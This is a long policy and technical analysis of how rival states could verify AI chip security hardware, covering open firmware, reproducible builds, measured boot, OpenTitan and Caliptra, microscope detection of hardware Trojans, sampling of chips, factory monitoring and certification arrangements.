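| Specification to source code | Public review, tests, mathematical proof | Reviewers miss a flaw, or the specification allows it |
| Source code to binary | Reproducible builds, diverse compilers | All the compilers contain the same trap |
| Binary to one chip | Measured boot, public log of releases | A setting changes what the firmware does, or the firmware changes after loading |
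| Loaded firmware to circuits | Physical inspection | A hardware Trojan makes honest code misbehave |

### From specification to source code

A specification describes what the firmware is supposed to do, but the code may do more. Reading the code can expose functions that testing would miss. Suppose the firmware shuts the chip down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A laboratory that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, but someone reading the code might notice the trigger in minutes.

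A careful saboteur would leave a flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was a missing check on the length of a message. It sat in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaw. Engineers write the specification as mathematical statements, for example that the firmware never sends anything except a pass-or-fail result and a signature. A computer then checks a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, including the 128-bit trigger. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, completed such a proof in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered 8,700 lines of code.

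A proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification allows a remote shutdown command, the proof will confirm that the command works. Most proofs also leave out timing and power use, so firmware could leak a secret through them while sending only permitted messages.

### From source code to binary

With a reproducible build, two parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ in harmless ways because compilers and other build tools insert the date, folder names or other details of the machine. Developers have to remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool. An outsider can recreate everything except the vendor's signature, so the two sides leave it out of the comparison.

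If the binary compiled from the published source matches the vendor's, the vendor added nothing after compiling it, but both sides may have used the same corrupted compiler. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to a login program. It also added this behavior to new versions of itself when it compiled them, so the backdoor survived without appearing in any source code.

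Engineers can catch this with a second, unrelated compiler:

1. They compile the source code of the suspect compiler with the second compiler.
2. They use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. They compare this new binary with the suspect compiler's own binary.

The program from the first step contains different bytes from the suspect compiler but should behave the same way, so the binary it produces in the second step should be identical to the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains a trap that is missing from its source code, the two binaries will differ. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trap. This method suits rival states because each can choose a compiler that the other had no part in making.

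### From binary to one chip

In measured boot, the chip combines the hashes of its firmware layers in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is the hash of the new layer, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is the hash function. Changing any layer changes the final value, and no later layer can restore the original. An inspector or host who has built the firmware from source can calculate the expected value and compare it with the one the chip signs.

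This also helps if an attacker uses a jolt of voltage to get unsigned firmware past secure boot, because the hash would still be wrong unless the attacker also disrupted the measurement. But the register records only what the chip loaded, so it will not reveal an attacker who later exploits a flaw in approved firmware to change that firmware while it runs.

The same firmware can also behave differently under different settings. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes settings on recent Nvidia chips that operators can change without a firmware update. One turns on confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's owner, and another configures the fast links between chips. A useful measurement therefore has to include settings. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open root of trust, requires this and gives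 the example of a debugging mode setting that lets an operator read unencrypted data.

Measured boot does not stop a vendor from signing a special version for one customer, but a public log can expose this. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can copy and that can't be shortened or rewritten unnoticed. Each side treats a chip as suspect if its firmware is not on the list. The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, so about 20 hashes can prove that a release is in a log of a million. The host and inspector have to compare their copies from time to time, or a dishonest log operator could show them different lists.

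Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed such a log for the firmware of server-management chips, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). Vendors currently sign this firmware as a single block, so nobody can update or measure one package separately. Under the proposal, each package would have its own log entry and its own measurement at boot. If a treaty used this method, a reviewer could check only the package that had changed instead of rechecking the whole image.

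A log of firmware versions would partly address the worry that Nvidia's next update to a chip like the H20 might contain a backdoor. China could see that a new version existed and, if the source were public, examine it before installing it. The log alone would not show whether the version was harmless.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already apply much of this to roots of trust. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG researchers recommend either one for the guarantee processor. Both are designed to hold keys and check firmware, and have far too little computing power to repeat samples of an AI chip's work. Either could form the secure core of a guarantee processor, with a faster processor beside it.

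OpenTitan is a complete security chip. Google developed it with partners, and lowRISC, an independent non-profit company, maintains it. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chip was shipping in Chromebooks in March 2026, and Google expected to put it in its data centres later that year. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the chip, but anyone may manufacture the design. OpenTitan's timeline lists a second design, which the chip company Rivos built in 2025.

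The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of the design. An owner can also take control of the chip's updates, so the manufacturer no longer has to sign each one. That would reassure a host, but an inspector would have to rely on measured boot to detect whether the host had installed different firmware.

Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, an outside laboratory, has also tested OpenTitan. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes exposing the silicon with chemicals and precision milling, then trying to extract keys and disrupt the chip with lasers. The tests are public, so a Chinese or American laboratory could repeat them. Fraunhofer's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures. Fraunhofer did the work with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has since joined the OpenTitan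 coalition, so a rival state would have good reason to repeat the tests itself.

Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into a larger chip, such as a server processor or an AI accelerator. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the full version. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is under 7 million transistors, excluding memory, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the number in an H100. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. According to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), outside firms formally verify properties of the circuit design, and the project publishes its tests and results.

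Anyone can use Caliptra or contribute to it, but four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Huawei's American research arm, Futurewei, belongs to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, but has no vote on these questions. A Chinese company could copy the design and develop its own version, but the two sides would then no longer be reviewing the same code.

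Caliptra is also less widely used than OpenTitan. CHIPS Alliance reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to it for their own cloud chips, and AMD for its server chips. But *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, 2025) found that no vendor had announced a specific product line using it by December 2025.

Neither project opens the whole chip. Caliptra's specification excludes the factory's own circuit designs, analogue parts, the physical layout's defences, testing after manufacture and the secure handling of keys at the factory. It also excludes attacks that remove the chip's packaging, which a state host could certainly carry out. Some parts are closed even to the chip's designers. bunnie studios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023), a post on hardware designer Andrew Huang's blog, warns that a factory could hide a backdoor in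 the blocks of fuses that store permanent data. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* presents Huang's own security chip as far more open than any other, but the chip is still only "mostly open".

An open root of trust can also sign measurements of closed firmware. In Caliptra's basic form, another part of the chip measures the main firmware and sends the result to Caliptra, which stores and signs it. If that part sent a false measurement, Caliptra would sign it.

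### Nvidia and Huawei firmware

Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but Menting reports that Nvidia still uses a proprietary root of trust for each of its chip families. On its Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H20 and H100, a small security processor starts from permanent memory. It checks a first piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the main management firmware. The driver that sends the first piece to the chip is open source, but the firmware is not.

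The published description of this process shows why being able to inspect a specification is a poor substitute for being able to inspect the code. According to Linux kernel documentation, the driver sends the chip the firmware's location, its signature and the public key for checking that signature. A forger could send a different key with a matching signature, so the chip must have some way of recognising Nvidia's key. The description omits this check. The chip probably performs it correctly, but a reader would need to see the code in the chip's permanent memory to be sure.

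The firmware runs on small processors inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 of them, including a management processor with access to everything in the chip. Some of the security code appears to be formally verified, but outsiders cannot check a proof about code they cannot see. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the chip's security works from scattered documents and experiments, and filled some gaps with reasoned speculation.

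Nvidia offers customers an attestation service that confirms a chip is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware. The service checks the chip against a list of correct values that Nvidia supplies, so it helps a customer who fears that a hacker has altered the chip, but not a host who fears Nvidia or the American government.

Huawei's Ascend AI chips are at least as hard to inspect. In 2025 Huawei said it would open up CANN, the toolkit developers use to program them, but CANN runs above the firmware. Huawei does not appear to have published the firmware's source code or a description of the boot process as detailed as the one for Nvidia's chips. An American inspector would therefore have even less to read about a Huawei chip than a Chinese host has about an Nvidia one.

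### Publication or private review

A company that will not publish its code might let a foreign government read it in private, as Huawei did at a centre in Britain. Private review can cover commercial secrets. But the reviewers must also be able to build the binary and check that it matches the firmware on the chips in use. Otherwise, the code they read may differ from the code the chips run.

Private review convinces only the government that does it. It also gives that government a reason to keep quiet about any flaw it could later exploit. The same temptation exists with published firmware, but a government that finds a flaw in public code has to assume that its rival may find it too.

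Microsoft has published the firmware for a chip that protects encryption keys in its servers, along with an independent audit report. In *Enforcing trust and transparency*, Microsoft said this mattered especially to regulated industries and to customers who need control over their own cloud. Having the code lets these customers hire another auditor instead of having to trust the first one.

### Whether openness helps attackers

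Published code lets attackers look for flaws without working out how the chip operates, and OpenTitan's public tests give them ready-made procedures for experimenting on it. The usual reply is the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security should depend on the key because a vendor can replace it if it is stolen, but cannot replace a design already in millions of chips.

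The reply is stronger for firmware than for physical protection. Petrie and Aarne note that the makers of the best tamper-resistant enclosures publish little about them, probably because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. A published map of the sensors would show an attacker where to drill. Some enclosures derive their keys from irregularities in their own walls, which differ from one device to the next. The two sides could publish the design of such an enclosure without revealing the weak points of any particular device.

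In a treaty, keeping the firmware secret would also do little to stop the most dangerous attacker, the state hosting the device, because that state may have helped design it. Secrecy would mainly shut out independent researchers who might otherwise report flaws.

AI has strengthened this argument. By late 2026 AI models can search large bodies of code for exploitable flaws, in binaries as well as source code, so keeping the source secret delays an attacker less than it used to. Such models can also help defenders find flaws before the chips are made. Each side should use its own models, since one from the other side might have been trained to overlook a particular flaw.

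AI can also write formal proofs, which used to take specialists years. A small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a Chinese host could accept a proof from an American AI model after running its own checker. People still have to read the specification closely, because a proof that the firmware meets the wrong specification would be useless.

Attackers keep an important advantage because they need only one flaw, and defenders then have to update every chip. Updates would take longer if both sides had to approve them. The code in a chip's permanent memory cannot be updated, so it is the code most worth proving correct before manufacture.

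### Which demands open firmware meets

| Demand | What open firmware contributes |
|---|---|
| The report is true | Some help. The inspector can see how the firmware produces a report, but a host could still steal the key or falsify the data going in |
| Nothing else leaks | Considerable help. The host can see what the firmware sends, but not what the circuits might leak |
| The mechanism does nothing else | The most help. Both sides can search for hidden functions, provided that all the firmware is open and matches what the chip loads |
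| Nobody can change it alone later | Detection only. A log exposes a new version, but whoever holds the signing key can still issue one |
| Nobody can misuse the authority behind it | None |

Open firmware comes closest to meeting the demand at the centre of the H20 dispute, that the chip contain no hidden functions. If Nvidia published all the H20's firmware in a form that others could rebuild, China could check for hidden functions itself, at least in the firmware. It would gain much less from seeing the code of a licensing scheme like the one Foster plans, because the code would not change who could refuse a licence.

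## Can anyone check that the chip matches its published design?

Even if China could rebuild and check all of the H20's firmware, the code would still run on circuits that China had neither designed nor made. A hardware Trojan in those circuits could make uncompromised firmware leak data or stop working, and no firmware update could remove it. To rule that out, someone has to compare the finished silicon with the design. Researchers have done this for whole chips, though only small ones made with older manufacturing processes.

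### From design file to finished chip

Engineers first write code that describes what the circuits should do. This code is the part that OpenTitan and Caliptra publish. Software translates the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation, such as checking whether two inputs are both 1. The factory supplies a library of a few hundred types of cell, and a chip can contain millions of copies. More software then places and connects the cells to produce the layout, a file that gives the exact shape of every layer of the chip.

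The factory, or foundry, turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils for light. It uses them to print the circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. Marks on the wafer keep each new mask aligned with the last to within nanometres, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Finally, the foundry or a contractor tests the chips, cuts up the wafer and puts each chip in a package.

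*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, identifies three of these stages as openings for an attacker: the design itself, its combination with circuits bought from other companies, and manufacture. On its ten-point scale, a conspiracy across all three stages rates 10, one without the manufacturer rates 8, and one without the designer rates 6. The scores rank the threats but don't measure them. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous than the manufacturer because a designer knows which conditions almost never arise in testing, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuits into a finished layout, where someone may notice them.

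In August 2026 America's National Security Agency (NSA) released a catalogue of 18 categories of threats to custom chips, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. A summary by Rambus, a chip company, shows that the threats extend to packaging and delivery. Packaging matters for AI chips because an accelerator's package holds stacks of memory as well as the processor, so an attacker could add or replace a piece of silicon there.

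Comparing a chip with its layout cannot reveal a Trojan that the designer put in the layout, because the two would match. China directed its complaint about the H20 at Nvidia, the chip's designer, so China would have to review the design as well. It would also have to confirm that the layout does what the published description says, in case a corrupted design tool had added something. Software can check this, but it needs the layout and the foundry's cell library, which is usually confidential.

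### Comparing chips with their layouts

In the standard public test of this kind of inspection, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) examined four chips for which they had both the silicon and the design files. Foundries had made the chips with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where a smaller number means smaller features.

The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files instead. It made ten random changes per chip, which had the same effect as adding four cells to the chip and replacing six. In total, this affected 40 of 3.4 million cells. A "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing where they were:

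1. It ground and etched away the back of each chip to expose the layer that contains the cells.
2. An electron microscope photographed this layer in small tiles, 4,225 of them for the 65 nanometre chip.
3. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the layout and cut out each cell.
4. The software compared each cell with another that had the same label, and flagged any that looked different. It also flagged apparent circuits in places where the layout showed only filler.

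| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. False alarms are less of a problem because a person can check a few hundred flagged cells by eye.

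The tests examined only one or two square millimetres of each chip. The main piece of silicon in an H100 covers about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the speed of the 28 nanometre test would need about three and a half years to photograph it. The features are also much smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that foundries make most AI chips with versions of a five-nanometre process. *T-TER* (2023), a paper on a different defence, concludes that full inspection after manufacture is infeasible at modern chip sizes.

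That judgement is fair for today's AI accelerators but too pessimistic for a small security chip. Caliptra has about 1.6 million logic gates, and the largest chip in the Bochum test had about 1.5 million cells. Gates and cells are not quite the same unit, but the comparison suggests that a laboratory could image the security core of a guarantee processor in a few days.

### Cells that look alike

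Poor images or cells that are hard to tell apart could have caused the three misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out. They looked only at each cell's vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They combined images of up to 50 copies of each cell type to get a clean dot pattern for that type. Their software then flagged any cell whose dots matched another type's pattern clearly better than the pattern for its labeled type.

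This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but increased them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, because the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the old and new methods together, since they fail for different reasons. The analysis needs little computing power. A laptop took 20 hours to find the dots on the 28 nanometre chip, and the other steps took less than a day.

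They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. Five pairs in the 28 nanometre library had identical patterns of dots, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. The 65 nanometre library had no identical pairs, but some were close. Swapping one of these cells for its lookalike would change how the chip behaves but not how it looks. The Bochum red team had chosen its replacements at random and happened to avoid such pairs, so its results overstate how well the method would work against a careful attacker. Dorschel and colleagues confirmed that such swaps could defeat a chip's security, using processor designs that they did not manufacture.

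The finding also weakens one of the NIST paper's reasons for ranking the manufacturer below the designer, because a manufacturer does not always need to add circuits that someone might notice.

Sharper images of the same layer would not distinguish cells whose patterns on it are identical. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells at 28 nanometres resembled each other more than cells at the larger sizes did, and they expect the problem to get worse as features shrink. Their prediction rests on four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to inspect a five-nanometre accelerator.

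Designers can avoid using lookalike cells. At 28 nanometres, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the test chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. The foundry could still insert an excluded cell, but it would look different from the one it replaced. Two rival states could write this rule into the specification of a shared chip, and each could check the layout for excluded cells before manufacture.

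The rule protects only against swapping one library cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues deliberately did not consider a foundry that alters the silicon's chemical treatment, and they argue that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do anything. Some microscope techniques can reveal differences in chemical treatment, but using them on a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

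### How many chips to inspect

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it. X-rays can image a chip without harming it, but they need a particle accelerator to show enough detail, and infrared images are not sharp enough. Inspectors therefore have to examine a random sample of chips and infer the condition of the rest.

Suppose that a share f of the chips has been altered, and that inspecting an altered chip reveals the change with probability d. Each inspection then has a probability fd of finding something, and the probability that k inspections find at least one altered chip is:

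P = 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ

| Share altered (f) | Chance of recognising an altered chip (d) | Chips inspected (k) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 300 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 300 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 3,300 | 95% |
| Any | 0 | Any number | 0% |

A sample of 300 is practical for a small chip. If each chip takes 36 hours to image, ten microscopes would finish in 45 days. But if the method can't detect the change, as with a pair of lookalike cells, d is zero and a larger sample would not reveal it.

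The formula also assumes that each inspection's result is independent of the others. In practice, a method that misses a change on one chip will probably miss the same change on all the others. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method can detect the change, and that if it can, it does so on every altered chip inspected. With 1% of chips altered, inspecting 300 chips would then reveal the change about 86% of the time, and no number of inspections could raise that above 90%. Adding a different kind of inspection would therefore help more than inspecting more chips with the same method.

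How small f can be depends on how the chips are made. A change to a mask affects every wafer the foundry prints with it. If every chip in the production run is altered, two inspections with d at 0.9 will find the change 99% of the time. But one mask can hold hundreds of copies of a small chip, and an attacker might alter only one of them. Inspectors can counter this by choosing chips from every position on the mask.

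Neither side should be able to influence which chips the inspectors pick. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on an online forum, suggests registering every chip in a batch and choosing the sample with a random number that anyone can verify. Someone could also seal a record of which chips have known alterations, then mix them into the sample. If a laboratory found 27 out of 30 altered chips, both sides could estimate d for changes of that kind. If it reported none, they would have reason to doubt its skill or honesty.

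The post also raises the opposite danger, that a laboratory could falsely report a Trojan. Once the chip is in pieces, nobody can use its secret key to authenticate it, so the accused side could deny that the pictures came from a genuine chip. Rivals would probably have to prepare and photograph the samples together.

### Combining several checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats from design through to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the most assurance for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. It also suggests ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets, and that neutral bodies take part in the checking.

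Earlier experiments support their conclusion. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measured how well different layout arrangements would hinder a foundry from inserting a Trojan. It covered more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs, and every defence left some way to insert a Trojan.

Testing a chip's behaviour has gaps too, because a Trojan may stay inactive until a rare condition occurs. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs that trigger such conditions in processors whose internal design the tester cannot see. On two open-source processors, the programs triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. This is useful for a buyer with no access to the design, but a Trojan could still be activated by an event the programs missed, or by several events in combination.

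Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order for the layers, starting with the cheapest:

| Layer | What it protects against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed design files and controls on who can change them | An intruder who alters the layout on its way to the foundry | A dishonest foundry |
| A design without lookalike cells | Exchanges that pictures cannot reveal | Other kinds of change |
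| Tests of behaviour and power use | Changes that affect normal operation | A Trojan with a rare trigger |
| Electron-microscope pictures of a sample | Visible changes, whatever triggers them | Altered chips outside the sample |
| Pictures that show chemical treatment | Some changes that leave the cells' shapes the same | Altered chips outside the sample |

The American military already varies its checks according to what is at stake. In 2022 the Department of Defense's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* set out how its programmes should choose one of three levels of assurance for custom chips and match their precautions to it. According to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the choice depends on how badly the country would suffer if the whole system failed or someone subverted it, and on how much the system relies on the chip.

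Two rivals could not adopt this scale unchanged, because it measures harm to one country. They might still agree to put a guarantee processor at the top of the scale, since it would handle the host's data and the inspector would rely on it for assurance about the host. The NSA's new guidance for custom chips also leaves a technical gap because, according to Rambus, it mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon, while AI accelerators combine several.

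### Older processes for the trusted part

Larger features are easier to photograph, and lookalike cells seem to be less common at those sizes. Both China and the United States have foundries that can make chips at 28 nanometres and above, so neither would have to depend on the other for a small security chip.

The main drawback of a 28 nanometre chip is that it is slower than a modern one. A version fast enough to repeat samples of an AI chip's work would be larger and use far more power. The two sides could use the older process only for the part that holds the keys and signs reports, but they would then have to trust a faster processor to repeat the samples.

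In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) proposed checking a chip's answers instead of its hardware. They noted that a chip from a trusted manufacturer might be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive than one from an advanced but untrusted foundry. In their scheme, the advanced chip does the work and produces a mathematical proof that the answer is correct, and the slow, trusted chip checks the proof. A wrong answer would fail this check. But the advanced chip could still leak the data it was working on while producing correct answers and proofs, so the scheme helps an inspector more than a host worried about spying.

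### Watching the factory

Observers could also try to stop anyone from altering the chips during manufacture. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the FlexHEG study's volume on relations between states, suggests locking some of the foundry's machines to the agreed design. Making anything else would require permission from a representative of an international body, who would also watch the production line through cameras. Finished chips would be imaged in detail, and independent researchers would receive randomly chosen devices to attack.

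To get a backdoor through these checks, an attacker would have to tamper with several machines unnoticed and add the backdoor to particular batches. It would then have to rig the random selection so that those batches went to a testing site it controlled, and hope that the final sampling or imaging missed them. This argument is persuasive only if different people run each step, because a government that controlled the foundry, the selection and the testing site would have a much easier task.

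The United States has tried a related approach for its own military chips. A congressional report from 2022, quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, describes a strategy called quantifiable assurance, in which sensors and data analysis cover each step of design and production at commercial companies. But this strategy involves a government and its suppliers, and a foundry would be much more reluctant to show detailed production data to a foreign rival.

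Inspectors would need to watch only a few plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that only two or three can run the five-nanometre process used for most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and they consider it feasible to track every chip from the foundry to its data centre. Tracking would show how many chips exist and where they go, but checking that the circuits match the design would require access to the masks and the production process, which are among TSMC's most valuable secrets. China also claims Taiwan as its territory, so the terms on which foreign inspectors entered the plants would themselves be a political dispute.

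### Splitting or duplicating manufacture

In split manufacturing, different foundries make different parts of a chip. One might make the transistors and another the upper layers of wiring, so that the first cannot easily tell what the circuits do. *ASSURE* (2020) describes split manufacturing as a way to stop a foundry from copying a company's design, but warns that it complicates the design process without guaranteeing security. The protection also depends on keeping the design secret, whereas both sides here would want it to be public, which would let the first foundry look up what it is making.

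Duplicate manufacture, as in the FlexHEG proposal for two guarantee processors from rival blocs, works with a public design. Comparing the two processors' outputs can catch a Trojan that no microscope would reveal, because the comparison tests what the chips do. If one processor approves a report that the other rejects, both sides know something is wrong, but not which processor is at fault.

Even if every answer matches, a Trojan in one processor could leak secrets through tiny changes in its power use or radio emissions, so the enclosure would have to block those routes.

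## Who would build and certify the shared hardware?

Someone has to design, manufacture and certify a guarantee processor that both sides rely on. Rivals could have a joint team design one processor, or each build their own version to a common standard. They could also hire a neutral manufacturer, or ask an independent body to certify whatever either side makes. Some of these arrangements can be combined. For example, two states could design a chip jointly and manufacture it separately.

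In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing security technology. They doubt that commercial security chips could serve permanently. Companies usually design these chips to resist attackers weaker than states, and usually build them into proprietary processors, which makes it hard for other manufacturers to copy only the security part. For a permanent standard, they think states could adapt an existing open-source processor and its firmware, because reviewers can check these afterwards. States might need to design a new enclosure together, because mathematical proof is much less useful for checking physical barriers.

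### A joint design

Aarne and Petrie want the designers to justify every choice to reviewers from all sides. They mention two American encryption standards in which people suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of planting weaknesses. In the 1970s the NSA changed tables in DES, a standard IBM had designed, without explaining why. Cryptographers later found that the changes protected DES against an attack not publicly known at the time. The suspicion was better founded for Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the American standards agency approved in 2006. Two cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output, but the standards agency did not drop it until 2014.

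Either side could still try to subvert a joint design. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a participant could insert a "verification backdoor" and use it to fake compliance. Reviewers may also have a reason not to report flaws, because a frank review would teach each side something about the other's skill at breaking hardware. An intelligence agency that knows how to defeat a proposed sensor must either reveal the attack to its rival or let the design go ahead with a flaw the agency can exploit.

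A joint design could still result in different chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. But Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. If TSMC and SMIC both manufactured the agreed circuits, each would use its own library of standard cells, and reviewers would have to check two layouts. Using only TSMC would avoid this but leave China dependent on a factory in Taiwan. A separate security chip made with an older process would not need TSMC.

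Nuclear inspections are a precedent for separate agencies relying on the same instrument. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in the European Union alongside Euratom, the EU's inspectorate, and plants in Argentina and Brazil alongside ABACC, which the two countries founded in 1991. The agencies share cameras and measuring instruments at some sites, but each must reach its own conclusions. ABACC is the closer parallel, because Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. But Argentina and Brazil had largely ended their nuclear rivalry before they founded ABACC, and the shared equipment monitors declared nuclear material and does not have to process secrets like those in a military AI model.

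### Two versions of one standard

If each side builds its own guarantee processors, it controls the layout and the factory and can easily subvert them. An American inspector would then gain little assurance from a Chinese guarantee processor inside a Chinese AI chip. Putting one processor from each bloc in every device would help, and Aarne and Petrie add that other countries could trust the pair as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

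The pair would need an enclosure that both blocs trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting an enclosure built by one bloc inside an enclosure built by the other, though the AI chip's heat would then have to escape through two sets of walls. Each bloc could instead make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to build enclosures their rival could not break. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc make the other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

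When the United States considered sharing technology for controlling nuclear weapons to help secure Pakistan's arsenal, the Pakistani government similarly feared that the technology might let the United States stop Pakistan from using its own weapons. Harack and colleagues report that no method available at the time could resolve this doubt.

Of the four arrangements, separate versions reveal the least about how each side designs and makes chips, because the two sides need to share only the standard and the finished parts. They also suit a divided industry, in which TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and SMIC makes Huawei's. But a device with parts from both blocs would require trade that current rules discourage. The United States has had Huawei on a trade blacklist since 2019, so an American company could need a licence to send it even a simple security chip.

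### A neutral manufacturer

Crypto AG shows that being based in a neutral country does not make a company trustworthy. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it. The company sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to others, whose messages the agencies could then read. Germany sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the business until 2018.

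The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, using internal CIA and BND histories. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The weakness was in the encryption method, so customers who opened their machines would have found no hidden transmitter. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they already suspected that the company had ties to the West.

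Whoever owned, staffed or supplied a neutral factory could subvert its chips in the same way, so the two sides would need to inspect the factory and its chips about as thoroughly as they would a rival's. The manufacturer would also see the full layout of every chip it made. This matters little for a security chip whose design is already public, but it would expose the design of an AI accelerator.

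TSMC is the obvious shared manufacturer for a guarantee processor built into the most advanced accelerators, but China would not regard it as neutral. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. More factories can make older chips, but ownership is still a problem. Singapore, for example, has large factories belonging to GlobalFoundries, an American company, and UMC, a Taiwanese one.

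### An independent certifier

The Common Criteria scheme shows how far states have gone in accepting each other's security tests. Licensed laboratories test products such as security chips, and national bodies issue certificates based on the results. Of the scheme's 36 members, 18 issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, and 18 only accept them. China, Russia and Taiwan are not members.

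China's absence from the Common Criteria recognition arrangement is more a political problem than a technical one. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a page from the scheme's users' forum, notes that countries outside the arrangement, such as China, may use the same international standard. Chinese and American laboratories could therefore describe their tests in the same terms, but their governments would still have to agree to accept each other's results.

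Even members normally recognise these certificates only up to the second-lowest of seven assurance levels, unless they have agreed detailed requirements for that kind of product. At that level, a product only has to resist attackers with basic abilities. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate for equipment that will protect classified information. If allies keep that right, rivals would probably demand their own tests of a chip that handles military AI work.

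Certificates also become outdated. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records a 2017 decision to archive certificates after five years. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019 because domestic demand was limited and its cybersecurity agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security. Under a treaty, the certifier would also have to examine each new firmware version.

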